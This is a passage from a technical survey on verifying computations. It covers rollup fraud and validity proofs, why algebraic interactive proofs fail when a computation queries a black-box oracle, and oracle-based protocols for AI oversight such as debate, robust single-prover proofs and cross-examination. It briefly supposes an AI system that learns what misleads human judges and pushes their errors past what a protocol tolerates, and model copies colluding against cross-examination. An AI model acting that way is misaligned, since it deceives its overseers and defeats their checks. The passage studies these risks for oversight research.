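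L2BEAT rates how far rollups depend on such groups. It puts Optimism's main network at Stage 1, because users could still withdraw their money if the operators turned malicious and the Security Council disappeared. The stricter Stage 2 requires that anyone can submit fraud proofs, that users have at least 30 days to leave before most upgrades, and that the council can act only on bugs that a program on Ethereum can verify. L2BEAT judged that one OP Stack rollup met only the first of these conditions.

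### Towards validity proofs

A rollup can avoid disputes by posting a validity proof with every assertion. Ethereum checks the proof, so users don't have to wait a week in case somebody objects, and no honest challenger has to watch the rollup or lock up money. In 2024, Nehab and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding for most purposes, because proving a computation that a laptop could run took a supercomputer.

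Costs have since fallen. In April 2025, Shoup estimated that proving an hour of Arbitrum One's blocks would cost about $150, and allowed ten times as much to be safe. With the fee for checking the proof, the higher figure comes to about 0.8 ETH an hour, or $14 million a year. If the rollup produced a proof only after a challenge, its regular cost would be the lost interest on a small bond, about $16 a year. In Shoup's hybrid protocol, the players use bisection against a few false assertions and switch to a full proof once there are about ten. The defender never needs more than 1.8 ETH, less than in either BoLD or Dave.

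Succinct's *Fault Proof Architecture* describes a design that replaces the OP Stack's bisection game with a single validity proof, which the prover generates only if someone challenges an assertion. Optimism chose Succinct as its first preferred proving partner in February 2026. On December 3, Optimism released its own software for resolving disputes with such proofs, though Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026) found no evidence that withdrawals from Optimism's main network had changed.

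Eclibra's *Экономика L2 в 2026* (2026) reports that Base, which collected 62 percent of all rollup fees in 2025, left the OP Stack on February 18, 2026. L2BEAT's *Risk Analysis* now lists Base as using proofs that settle a dispute in a single transaction.

These systems are still optimistic rollups with a waiting period, because a challenger needs time to get past censorship. Shoup adds that rollups may be unwilling to rely on validity proofs alone, because a flaw in the proof software could let a false assertion through. A Security Council could correct the error, but an attacker might censor the council too, so the rollup would again have to wait about a week.

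## Why algebraic proofs fail when the computation consults a black box

A validity proof for a rollup works because everybody has the program, so the prover and the verifier can break each step into gates and rewrite the gates as polynomials. Some computations contain steps that nobody can rewrite this way. For example, a program might ask a human judge whether each of 100,000 documents is misleading and count the ones the judge says are. If two competing servers report different counts, the client can settle the dispute by asking the judge only about the document they disagree on. Sumcheck and GKR fail on such a program, and no other proof from a single server lets the verifier check the exact count without repeating a large share of the questions.

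### Computing with an oracle

An *oracle* is a function that a machine can query without access to its inner workings. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which the machine writes a string on a special tape and the oracle's answer appears on another tape in the next step. A query counts as one step, however hard the function would be to compute. The oracle can represent a human judge, a hash function or a huge table of random bits.

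PSPACE^A is the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory and an oracle A. In IP^A, the prover and the verifier can both query A. A theorem *relativizes* if, for every oracle A, it remains true when the computation and all parties can query A.

Proofs that work by simulating a machine usually relativize, because the simulation can pass each query on to the oracle. For example, the polynomial-space program that computes the best prover's chance of success can make the verifier's queries itself, so IP^A is contained in PSPACE^A for every oracle A. The proof of the other direction, that PSPACE is contained in IP, uses polynomials and does not relativize.

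In the security proofs for Fiat-Shamir, only the protocol queries the oracle, whereas here the computation being verified itself queries one.

### Where the verifier gets stuck

Take an oracle A that answers 0 for the string 00 and 1 for 01, 10 and 11. The prover claims that the four answers add up to 3. To use sumcheck, the parties need a polynomial, and the multilinear extension of the answers is Ã(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The table shows two runs over the field with 101 elements, with challenges 10 and 20. In one, the prover is honest. In the other, it claims a sum of 2 and behaves as if A answered 0 for 11:

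| | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 3 | 2 |
| First message | X + 1 | 1 |
| Claim after the challenge 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Second message | 10 − 9X | 10 − 19X |
| Final claim about Ã(10, 20) | 32 | 34 |

Both provers pass the check in each round, so the outcome depends on the last step, where the verifier has to evaluate Ã at (10, 20). If A were an ordinary OR gate, the verifier would know the formula x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and get 32. But A is an oracle that accepts only strings of bits, so the verifier can't query it at (10, 20).

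The verifier could query all four strings and compute Ã(10, 20) from the answers, but for strings of 100 bits this would take 2¹⁰⁰ queries. It cannot skip any of them, because changing any single answer changes the value of the extension at every point with no coordinate equal to 0 or 1. This sensitivity is why the last check is so effective when the verifier has a formula, but it also means that the verifier cannot perform the check with only a few queries to a black box.

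GKR fails at the same point. To finish the sumcheck for a layer, the verifier adds or multiplies two claimed values from the layer below, such as 52 and 72 in the earlier example. For a gate that queries an oracle, the verifier would instead need Ã(52, 72).

The prover can get around this by listing all the queries and answers and treating the list as part of the circuit's input. It can then use GKR to prove that the program makes these queries and gets the claimed result from these answers. But the verifier still has to check each answer against the oracle. This works well for a program that takes a trillion steps but makes only 1,000 queries. For the program that counts misleading documents, the verifier would have to ask the judge all 100,000 questions again.

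### Oracles that separate IP from PSPACE

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay introduced the study of relativized questions in 1975. They found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. A proof that works for every oracle therefore cannot settle whether P = NP. Many researchers took such conflicting results as a sign that a question was out of reach. John Hopcroft wrote in 1984 that nobody had solved a problem with conflicting results like these.

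Interactive proofs provided the first natural counterexample. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recounts that he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle in 1986 for which some problems in coNP have no interactive proofs. coNP includes the problem of showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. They conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. Three years later, Fortnow helped disprove this conjecture by co-inventing sumcheck.

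*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that the separation holds for almost every oracle, not just a contrived one. If each answer of A is an independent coin toss, then with probability 1, PSPACE^A is not contained in IP^A. This refuted Charles Bennett and Gill's hypothesis that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one.

The proof uses the problem of deciding, given a length n, whether the oracle A answers 1 for an odd number of the 2ⁿ strings of that length. A program can query every string while storing only its current position and one bit for the parity, so the problem is in PSPACE^A. But changing any single answer changes the parity. With n = 100, a verifier that makes a million queries reads fewer than one in 10²⁴ of the answers, so it will almost certainly miss the change.

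Suppose that the verifier accepts a true claim about A with probability above 2/3, and that changing one of A's answers makes the claim false. If the verifier reads that answer with probability below 1/3, the same prover strategy still makes it accept with probability above 1/3, so it fails for at least one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues use this pairing to show that, for each large enough n, any given verifier is right for at most two thirds of all oracles. They then pick lengths so far apart that the verifier's queries for one length never reach the next. The verifier's chance of being right for the first k of these lengths is at most (2/3)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. There are only countably many verifiers, so for a random oracle, with probability 1, none of them works.

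Chang and colleagues also prove that interaction itself relativizes if the verifier's error may be extremely large. They use the simple protocol from which Rothblum's argument starts, where the verifier repeatedly picks a random half of the computation until a single step remains. This works for every oracle because the verifier can make that step's query itself, but the error is still 1 − 1/T. Repeating the protocol about T times would reduce the error, but the verifier might then make as many queries as the program. Algebra normally makes so many repetitions unnecessary, but not when the computation queries an oracle.

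### Algebrization

The algebraic protocols need only an oracle's answers at field points, not a description of how it works. Aaronson and Wigderson turned this observation into a definition in *Algebrization* (2008). A theorem that a class C is contained in a class D *algebrizes* if C^A is contained in D^Ã for every oracle A and every low-degree extension Ã of A. The machines in D can thus query the extension at any field point, while those in C can query only the original oracle.

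When the verifier can query Ã, the interactive proof for PSPACE works again. In the example, the verifier queries Ã at (10, 20), gets 32 and rejects the cheating prover's value of 34. Aaronson and Wigderson use this approach to prove that PSPACE^A is contained in IP^Ã, and they show that the other known results based on arithmetization algebrize too.

The definition lets the verifier, but not the computation, query Ã because the computation's queries would contain field elements written in binary. Arithmetizing those bits would require an extension of Ã, which the verifier would have to query too, and so on. Fortnow had earlier shown that IP equals PSPACE for oracles that contain this infinite sequence of extensions. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, 2025) reports that later work avoided the sequence for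 multilinear extensions, but that it is unclear whether this is possible when the degree in each variable can be 2.

Access to an extension can be far more powerful than access to the oracle. As with the extension of a formula, multiplying the value at the point where every coordinate is 1/2 by 2ⁿ gives the sum of all 2ⁿ answers. In the field with 101 elements, 1/2 is 51, and Ã(51, 51) = 26. Multiplying by 4 gives 104, which equals 3 in this field, the correct sum. One query to the extension replaces four to the oracle here, and would replace 2¹⁰⁰ for strings of 100 bits (in a field large enough to hold the sum).

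Aaronson and Wigderson introduced algebrization mainly to show the limits of existing techniques. There are oracles for which NP^Ã is contained in P^A, and others for which NP^A is not contained in P^Ã, so any proof that settles whether P = NP must use non-algebrizing techniques. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017), in *Affine Relativization*, point out that combining two theorems that algebrize might produce one that does not, and they propose a more robust definition.

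### How many queries the verifier needs

The theorem of Chang and colleagues concerns a computation that makes exponentially many queries. With a random oracle, a client that delegates a computation of T steps cannot, in general, verify the result with noticeably fewer than T queries.

Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, proved this for probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), the long proofs that Kilian's argument hashes. For some T-step computations with a random oracle, no PCP verifier runs in o(T) steps, a number that becomes a negligible fraction of T as T grows.

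The result also covers interactive proofs, because any interactive proof becomes a PCP if one writes down the prover's replies to every possible sequence of verifier messages. This string can be exponentially long, but the verifier reads only the replies for one conversation, so it takes no more time than in the interactive proof.

This does not yet rule out arguments, which have to be sound only against bounded provers. For some algebraic oracles, short arguments exist even though comparable PCPs do not. For random oracles, however, Barbara and colleagues proved that for some T-step computations, the verifier in any argument must make on the order of T queries. This holds even if the argument is interactive, the messages are long, and the verifier can do any amount of other work.

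The main idea is easiest to see with a program that makes 1,000 fixed queries and outputs the parity of the answers. Suppose there were an argument for this program in which the honest prover always convinces the verifier and the verifier makes only 10 queries. A cheating prover can then attack it as follows:

1. It picks one of the 1,000 queries at random.
2. It runs the honest prover's program, but whenever that program makes the chosen query, it supplies the opposite answer.
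3. It claims the parity that follows from the altered answers, which is always wrong.

The prover sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if the oracle really gave the altered answer. The verifier can detect the change only by making the chosen query itself. Until then, everything it receives is the same whether the answer is real or altered, so its 10 queries include the chosen one with probability at most 10/1,000. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 99 percent.

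Cryptography doesn't help, because the prover can cheat without breaking a cryptosystem or finding a hash collision. Cheating takes only slightly more work than proving honestly, which must be efficient for delegation, so the attack is efficient too. The attack also works for typical oracles, because changing one answer of a random oracle gives another that is equally likely.

With v queries, the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at least 1 − v/1,000. At 500 queries, this lower bound is one half. To get the soundness error below one in 1,000, the verifier has to make all 1,000 queries. Even if it may reject true claims up to a third of the time and accept false ones up to a third of the time, it needs at least 334 queries.

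Barbara and colleagues prove a similar limit for nondeterministic programs, where the prover has a certificate for its claim. For some of these programs, an argument must be about as long as the longest possible certificate, even if the verifier makes many more queries than the program does. When the program has no oracle, Kilian's argument is much shorter than this.

These limits explain why the practical systems described earlier have to prove hash functions gate by gate. A chain of a million SHA-256 hashes is easy to verify because SHA-256 has a known circuit, and the proof covers that circuit a million times. If proofs relativized, the prover could treat the hash function as a black box, and the size of its circuit would not matter. Cryptographers have instead designed hash functions with small arithmetic circuits, and Chiesa and Liu see their theorem as strong evidence that this work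 is necessary.

The limits apply only to some computations. Suppose a judge compares essays two at a time and is always consistent. Sorting 10,000 essays takes more than 118,000 comparisons in the worst case, but a verifier can check a proposed order with 9,999 comparisons of neighboring essays. Parity is hard to verify because every answer affects the result and none can be predicted from the others. Verification is easier when no single answer can change the result, as in the robust computations of the next section.

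A random oracle is also an extreme case. Chiesa and Liu point out that if a verifier could learn an oracle from a few queries, it could replace the oracle with a program and use the usual proofs. A judge's verdicts on similar documents are probably similar, so one could train a model to predict them. But the proof would then be about the model's verdicts, and would guarantee nothing in cases where the judge disagrees with the model.

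### Human judges and AI safety

In debate, an AI safety method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, usually a human. It is modeled on interactive proofs, with the AI systems as provers and the judge as verifier. Since June 2025, this line of research has had an explicit rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

A human judge looks like an oracle, because the judge can say whether an argument is convincing but nobody has a circuit for the judge's reasoning. If 0 means "not convincing" and 1 means "convincing", sumcheck would require a verdict on an argument whose features have values such as 10 and 20, and no such argument exists. IP = PSPACE therefore gives no reason to expect that one AI system could prove equally difficult claims to a human. The corresponding theorem for two competing provers does hold for every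 oracle.

The rule is informal, and "non-relativizing result" has no exact definition here. Someone may find a useful exception. That would be welcome because techniques that do not relativize are often stronger. The rule applies only when the verifier is something like a human. If the verifier is a program whose code is available, the algebraic methods may work.

Relativizing is also not enough to make a protocol safe or practical. An oracle that every party can query represents human judgment and its limits, but the provers in these theorems can work out everything that follows from its answers. Real AI systems have intuitions that they cannot fully explain or check, and modeling those intuitions requires a second oracle.

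## One prover with a black-box judge: robust computations and low-degree oracles

The attack on the parity program needs only one false answer, because every answer affects the result. If a cheating prover had to falsify thousands of answers, the verifier could catch it by checking a random sample. In *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi use this idea to build single-prover proofs for programs whose result changes only if many of the black box's answers are falsified. They also give a protocol that doesn't need this condition but requires the black box to be a low-degree polynomial.

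### Robust computations

A program is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a program queries a judge on whether each of 100,000 documents is misleading, then outputs whether more than half are. If the judge labels 60,000 misleading, any 9,999 answers can change without affecting the output, so the program tolerates changes to just under 10 percent of them. If the judge labels 50,001 misleading, a single change can reverse the output.

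Chen, Kalai and Xi require robustness on every input, whereas Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, require it only for the input in question. Their proof would cover the case of 60,000 documents but not 50,001, and the verifier has to know in advance that the input is not borderline.

The definition needs more care when an answer can change later questions. Suppose a program first asks whether English or Scottish law governs a contract, and then asks 999 questions about that legal system. A wrong first answer changes all the later questions, but it should still count as one error.

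Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore divide the oracle calls into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The program computes its level 1 questions and receives the oracle's answers, some of which are changed. It then computes its level 2 questions from the changed answers and receives the oracle's answers to these new questions, some of which are changed in turn, and so on. The program is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever the changes across all levels affect at most a fraction ε of the calls.

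Under this definition, the contract program tolerates even one error only if the questions about the wrong legal system would lead to the same result. A program that finds a faulty clause by binary search, using 20 questions that each depend on the previous answer, tolerates no errors if any wrong answer sends it to the wrong clause.

### One level of questions

Assume first that no question depends on an earlier answer. The prover again lists every question with its answer, but the verifier no longer has to check the whole list. The protocol has four steps:

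1. The parties run an interactive proof of proximity for the property that the program gives the claimed result when it uses the answers in the list. At the end, the verifier needs to read about 1/ε entries.
2. The prover sends these entries.
3. The verifier puts each of these questions to the oracle and compares the answers.
4. The parties use GKR to check that these are the questions the program asks.

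If the claim is false, the true list gives a different result from the claimed one. By robustness, so does every list that differs from the true list in at most a fraction ε of its entries. The true list is therefore far from having the property, and a verifier that could read it would probably reject. The verifier has to get the entries from the prover instead, but steps 3 and 4 ensure that they match the true list. Without step 4, the prover could correctly answer questions the verifier didn't ask, such as questions about harmless documents the prover chose itself.

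If the program makes ℓ oracle calls and its circuit has depth D, the verifier takes about εℓD + 1/ε + n steps. A larger ε means fewer oracle queries but a longer proof of proximity. The verifier can always use a smaller ε than the program tolerates. With a million calls and ε = 1/1,000, the first two terms are each about 1,000 if we ignore the depth, and the verifier makes roughly 1,000 oracle queries instead of a million.

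### Several levels

Step 4 no longer works if questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier cannot use GKR on a computation that queries the oracle. With two levels, the parties could try a second proof of proximity to show that the level 2 questions follow from the level 1 entries. But this guarantees only that *some* list close to the true level 1 list leads to these questions.

A prover can exploit this because one change in level 1 may change every question in level 2. If level 1 has 1,000 entries and the proof tolerates 10 changes, the prover has more than 10²³ ways to choose which entries to change. It can choose after it learns which level 2 entries the verifier requests. The first proof of proximity is then no longer about a fixed list, so its guarantee fails.

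Chen, Kalai and Xi repair this with checksums like those in the batching protocols. The prover sends checksums of every level at the start, and each proof of proximity also shows that the level's entries match its checksums. The input determines the true level 1 list, and at most one list close to it has the right checksums. That list determines the level 2 questions and the oracle's answers to them, and again at most one close list matches. Repeating this argument at every level shows that the checksums commit the prover to a single list, with errors in at most a fraction ε of the calls. Robustness is defined for exactly such lists, so the result must be correct.

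The parties work from the highest level down. Each proof of proximity checks the questions the prover sent for the level above, and GKR checks the level 1 questions, which depend only on the input. Because the levels share the allowance for errors, the proofs for lower levels must be stricter. With five levels and ε = 1 percent, the proofs use 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 percent, from the lowest level to the highest. The verifier reads about 1,142 entries in total, up to constant factors, compared with 100 for a single level. For a program in which every question depends on the one before, the verifier would make more queries than the program does.

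### Committing to the list

The cryptographic version is simpler, and the number of levels doesn't matter. The prover builds a hash tree on its list and sends the root. It then uses Kilian's argument to show that it knows a list with this root, and that the program, given the listed answers, makes the listed queries and outputs the claimed result. The verifier then picks 2/ε random entries, the prover opens them, and the verifier checks their answers with the oracle.

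For a program with a million oracle calls and a robustness of 1 percent, the verifier checks 200 answers. If the claim is false, more than 10,000 of the listed answers must be wrong. The probability that the sample misses all of them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With 1,375 checks, it is less than one in a million. The same numbers of checks give the same bounds for a program with a billion calls.

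Guan and colleagues replace the hash tree with saving and restoring the prover's state, which the verifier can do when the prover is an AI model on its own machine. The prover computes an encoded record of the whole computation but doesn't send it. For each position it wants to read, the verifier restores the prover to its state just after it finished the record and asks for that position alone. The prover has no memory of the other requests, so it cannot adapt its answers to them. This is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

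Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that uses only six pixels of an image and identifies the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. The program queried it on up to 67 million different six-pixel views and output whether the classifier assigned most of them to a given digit. The median robustness was 30 to 32 percent, so about 80 queries were enough for a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. For the largest programs, proving took about 60 times as long as running the program directly.

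The test is little evidence of which realistic tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues selected images for which a small version of the program tolerated errors in at least an eighth of the answers. They also point out that the verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. A prover becomes useful when the program processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions.

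### Oracles that are polynomials

If the oracle is a polynomial P of low degree over a large field, and the parties can query it at any field point, the program need not be robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi give an argument for this case in which the verifier makes a single query:

1. The prover finds a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the program's questions. It computes F(z) = P(G(z)), whose values at the same points are the answers, and commits to both polynomials.
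2. The prover uses Kilian's argument to show that the program gives the claimed result when it takes its answers from F, and that its questions are the values of G.
3. The verifier picks a random field element u, and the prover opens G(u) and F(u). The verifier queries the oracle at G(u) and accepts only if the answer is F(u).

The two-bit oracle from the previous section has the extension x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. If a program queries it at 00 and 11, and we number these queries 0 and 1 to keep the formulas short, then G(z) = (z, z) and F(z) = 2z − z². To change the second answer from 1 to 0, a prover needs a different polynomial, such as z − z². Over the field with 101 elements, if the verifier picks u = 10, it queries the oracle at (10, 10) and gets 20 − 100 = 21. The false polynomial gives 10 − 100 = 11, so the verifier rejects.

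One query is enough because a single wrong answer makes F a different polynomial from P(G(z)), and the two can agree at only a negligible fraction of points. For a million questions, a P of degree 100 and a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, they agree at no more than about 100 million points. The protocol therefore works even for parity.

In 2022, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner used such curves in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* to verify long computations in stages, where each new proof also shows that the previous proof was valid. The verifier usually queries a random oracle, so the next proof has to cover those queries. They replaced the random oracle with a random low-degree polynomial, whose values at 0/1 points are still random. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, there are short non-interactive arguments for computations that query this polynomial, including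 computations that check earlier arguments of the same kind.

In their method, a curve through all the questions in a batch reduces the many claimed answers to one claim at a random point on the curve. The verifier adds this claim to the next batch instead of querying the oracle to check it. The random point comes from an oracle query, which adds another claim, so the verifier always carries two claims forward. Only the last two claims need to be checked, however many batches there were.

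The table compares the four protocols of Chen, Kalai and Xi. Here d is the number of levels, and the entries ignore constants, logarithmic factors, the length of the questions, and the security parameters:

| Setting | Sound against | Rounds | Verifier's time | Oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust program, one level | every prover | D | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Robust program, d levels | every prover | dD | d·(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε |
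| Robust program, hash tree | bounded provers | constant | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Any program, low-degree oracle | bounded provers | log n | n | 1 |

### Are tasks with human judges robust?

Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judges. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. This is a good reason to design robust tasks, but many important ones are not robust. In one of the paper's own examples, every passage of a legal contract has to be correct. If the judge approves all 1,000 passages, changing one answer changes the result. A program that checks whether at least 95 percent of the passages are correct would tolerate some errors, but it would also approve a contract with one disastrous clause. The same problem arises in any search for something rare and serious, such as a single backdoor in a large program.

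Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions and changing any one answer can alter the result. If 11 judges who always agree answer each question, it takes six changed answers to reverse one vote, so the program tolerates any five errors among 11,000 answers, or 1 in 2,200. The hash tree protocol would then need 4,400 checks, more than the original 1,000 questions. Adding judges hardly helps, because the tolerated fraction stays below 1 in 2,000. For parity, no other form of redundancy could do much better, since one that did would lead to a short argument of the kind that Barbara and colleagues ruled out.

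Majority votes make the answers more reliable if the judges err independently. If each of the 11 judges is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. But if the same 5 percent of documents mislead all the judges, the majority is wrong about those documents however many judges there are. The protocols verify only that the result follows from the judges' answers. If the program tolerates errors in up to 1 percent of the answers, the result is the same as correct answers would give, as long as the judges' errors stay within that limit. An AI system that wrote the documents might have learned what misleads people, and could push the judges' errors past the limit.

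The protocols also assume that the honest prover knows the oracle's answers. In practice, an AI system would have to predict the judge's answers, because asking the judge 100,000 questions would take the effort the protocol is meant to save. Suppose its predictions are right 99.5 percent of the time. The program may tolerate the errors, but with 200 checks, the verifier finds at least one mismatch with probability 63 percent and rejects an honest prover. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need thousands of checks to tell an error rate of 0.5 percent from one above 1 percent. In 5,000 checks, it would expect 25 mismatches in the first case and more than 50 in the second. An oracle is also a fixed function, whereas people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days.

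The protocol also assumes that the verifier has the program. In the contract example, someone would have to write down in advance which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to verify tasks for which nobody can write such a program.

### Querying a judge or a database at field points

The low-degree protocol does not work with a human judge, who cannot answer questions at field points. If the judge is an AI model, one could in principle turn its circuit into a polynomial, but the degree roughly doubles with each layer of gates. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner note that standard hash functions have depths from 25 to about 3,000, and even a depth of 25 gives a degree of about 33 million. If the circuit is available, the verifier could also use an ordinary proof that covers the model gate by gate.

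Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest databases as an application, because any table has a low-degree extension. But for a database with a trillion entries, answering the verifier's one query would take about a trillion steps, because every entry affects the value. The extension has 40 variables, so for a program with a million lookups, F can have a degree of about 40 million, and the honest prover would need about that many values of the extension to construct it. The verifier would also have to trust whoever answers its query.

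If such a trusted party exists, it can instead sign its ordinary answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes an oracle that returns each answer with a digital signature on the question and the answer. The prover collects the signatures while running the program, then gives a short argument that the program leads to the claimed result and that every answer has a valid signature. The verifier doesn't have to query the oracle. This works for every program, robust or not, if collision-resistant hash functions exist.

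The argument can also keep the prover's data secret. For example, a laboratory could sign its test results for a new drug, and the drug's developer could prove to a business partner that the drug passed, without revealing its structure. With the protocols for robust programs, the partner would have to repeat some of the tests, and just asking for one would reveal the structure.

However, the signer must be honest and keep its signing key safe. Signatures also save work only for the people who check the result. The judge must still answer every question the program asks, because the prover cannot replace a signature with a prediction. For 100,000 documents, a human judge would have to sign 100,000 verdicts.

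## Competing provers before a black-box judge: which techniques carry over

Adding a second prover that contradicts the first removes the need for the program to be robust and for the oracle to be a polynomial. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way, rewarding the debater that a human judge picks as the winner. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system submits a large change to a program and the other reviews it. They narrow their dispute to which version of a library the program uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

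### Debate as a proof system

A *debate* has two provers, A and B, and a verifier, all with access to the same oracle. Prover A argues that a claim about the input x is true, and B argues that it is false. They exchange messages that everyone can read, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. If the claim is true, A needs a strategy that makes the verifier accept with probability at least c, whatever B does. If it is false, B needs a strategy that keeps this probability at s or below, whatever A does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires c > 1/2 and s < 1/2. If nobody tosses coins, c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins.

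As with a single prover, the AI systems predict the human judge's answers, so only the verifier's queries take human time.

### Quantified formulas as games

Debates with a polynomial-time verifier decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, even relative to every oracle, because a quantified formula already describes a game. For example, the earlier formula is true when exactly one of its two variables is true. With ∀x₁ ∃x₂ in front, B picks x₁, then A picks x₂ and wins by choosing the opposite bit. With ∃x₂ ∀x₁ in front, A picks first, and B wins by copying A's bit.

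In general, A picks the "there exists" variables and B picks the "for all" variables. The statement is true exactly when A can win against every choice B makes. The judge then evaluates the formula once, on the bits they chose. The formula may contain oracle queries because the judge never has to evaluate it at a field point such as (10, 20), which sumcheck would require.

The full proof has two directions. First, a program with polynomial memory can work out who wins a debate by going through the possible debates one at a time. This works as it does for interactive proofs, except that B also makes the best moves for its own side. The program passes the verifier's queries to the oracle.

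The other direction starts with any program that uses polynomial memory and an oracle, where the query it is writing counts as part of its memory. The proof of IP = PSPACE turned such a program into a formula by repeatedly splitting its run at a midpoint. In the debate, A names the midpoint and B picks a half, and they repeat this until one step is left. This takes about S rounds for a program with S bits of memory. The verifier then checks that step, which contains at most one oracle query.

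This protocol handles the parity problem that separated IP from PSPACE. For the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, A states the parity for those that begin with 0 and for those that begin with 1, and the judge checks that the two are consistent with A's overall claim. If that claim is false, one of the two parities is false, and B picks that half. After 100 rounds of halving, one string is left, and the judge queries the oracle on it.

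However, B has to know the parity of 2⁹⁹ answers to pick the right half. In the general game, the honest player may have to solve a PSPACE problem before every move. Irving and colleagues allow the debaters unlimited computing power for this reason. They describe the theorem as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *doubly efficient debate* limits the honest debater to time polynomial in the length of the computation, but requires it to win on either side against an opponent with unlimited power. For a program with T steps and S bits of memory, the honest debater takes about T·log T steps and the verifier about S·log T, and the number of judge queries does not depend on T. The program may also check a solution that debater A proposes together with a justification. In exchange, the protocol covers only arguments that a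 debater can write out in full and that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end.

### One question instead of 1,024

Suppose a program goes through a contract with 1,024 clauses and keeps a list of obligations. For each clause, it asks the judge whether the clause conflicts with anything on the list, and adds the clause if it does not. One wrong verdict can change every later question, so the program is not robust. Checking the whole run requires asking the judge 1,024 questions in order, which takes about 85 hours at five minutes each.

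In a debate, both sides run the program with predicted verdicts. Suppose they predict the same verdicts up to clause 699, but A wrongly predicts that the judge will accept clause 700, and their lists differ from then on. Bisection compares the lists at ten points:

| Clauses processed | 512 | 768 | 640 | 704 | 672 | 688 | 696 | 700 | 698 | 699 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same list? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

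Both sides accept the list as it stands after 699 clauses. The judge receives that list and answers one question about clause 700. Bisection carries over to black-box judges because it requires no formula for what happens inside a step.

The honest debater must predict the judge's verdicts very accurately. If it is right 99.5 percent of the time, it gets about five of the 1,024 verdicts wrong, and its chance of getting all of them right is 0.6 percent. An opponent that finds any of these errors can win. Whether debaters need only an approximately correct model of the judge is one of the open problems in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper.

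The paper also gives a version for judges whose answers to the same question can vary. A states the probability of each verdict, and B can challenge one of these probabilities, which the verifier then estimates by asking the judge the same question repeatedly. The number of queries is proportional to K², where K measures how much small shifts in the judge's probabilities can change the program's result. This number does not depend on T, but with the constants in the written protocol it is about 20 million for K = 1.

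### Hash trees and cross-examination

If the lists are long, the judge can compare their hashes instead, as in refereed delegation. Hash trees carry over unchanged because the debaters hash the judge's verdicts as data and nobody has to prove how the judge reached them.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, proposed using *cross-examination* in debate to hold a debater to one account without cryptography. The judge puts separate questions to separate copies of the same debater. In the contract example, one copy of A might state an entry on the list after 699 clauses, and another the verdict on clause 700. No copy knows what the others were asked, so none can adapt its answer to theirs. A's possible answers therefore form a fixed table, and B can point to an error in it. With a language model, the judge only has to remove the earlier messages from the model's context. The method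 fails if the copies can communicate or if the model gives different answers to the same question.

A table of this kind can be too long to write down, so with unbounded debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to all problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Two cooperating provers reach the same class using algebra.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a judge has to read. For a circuit with s gates, A writes down the value of every gate, and B names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's label (log s bits) and three values, for a total of log s + 3 bits. The debaters can apply the same method to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, A writes out the judge's evaluation step by step, and B names a faulty step. Reading a number of bits proportional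 to log n is then enough for every problem in PSPACE.

No protocol can do much better, since a judge must read at least log n bits for any function that depends on all n input bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read and err a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits. For an input of about a million bits, the minimum is 20 bits, while the bound for a circuit with n³ gates is 63. These figures count only reading, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would add to them. If a gate represents such a question, the judge has to read the whole question.

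### Algebra, samples and batches

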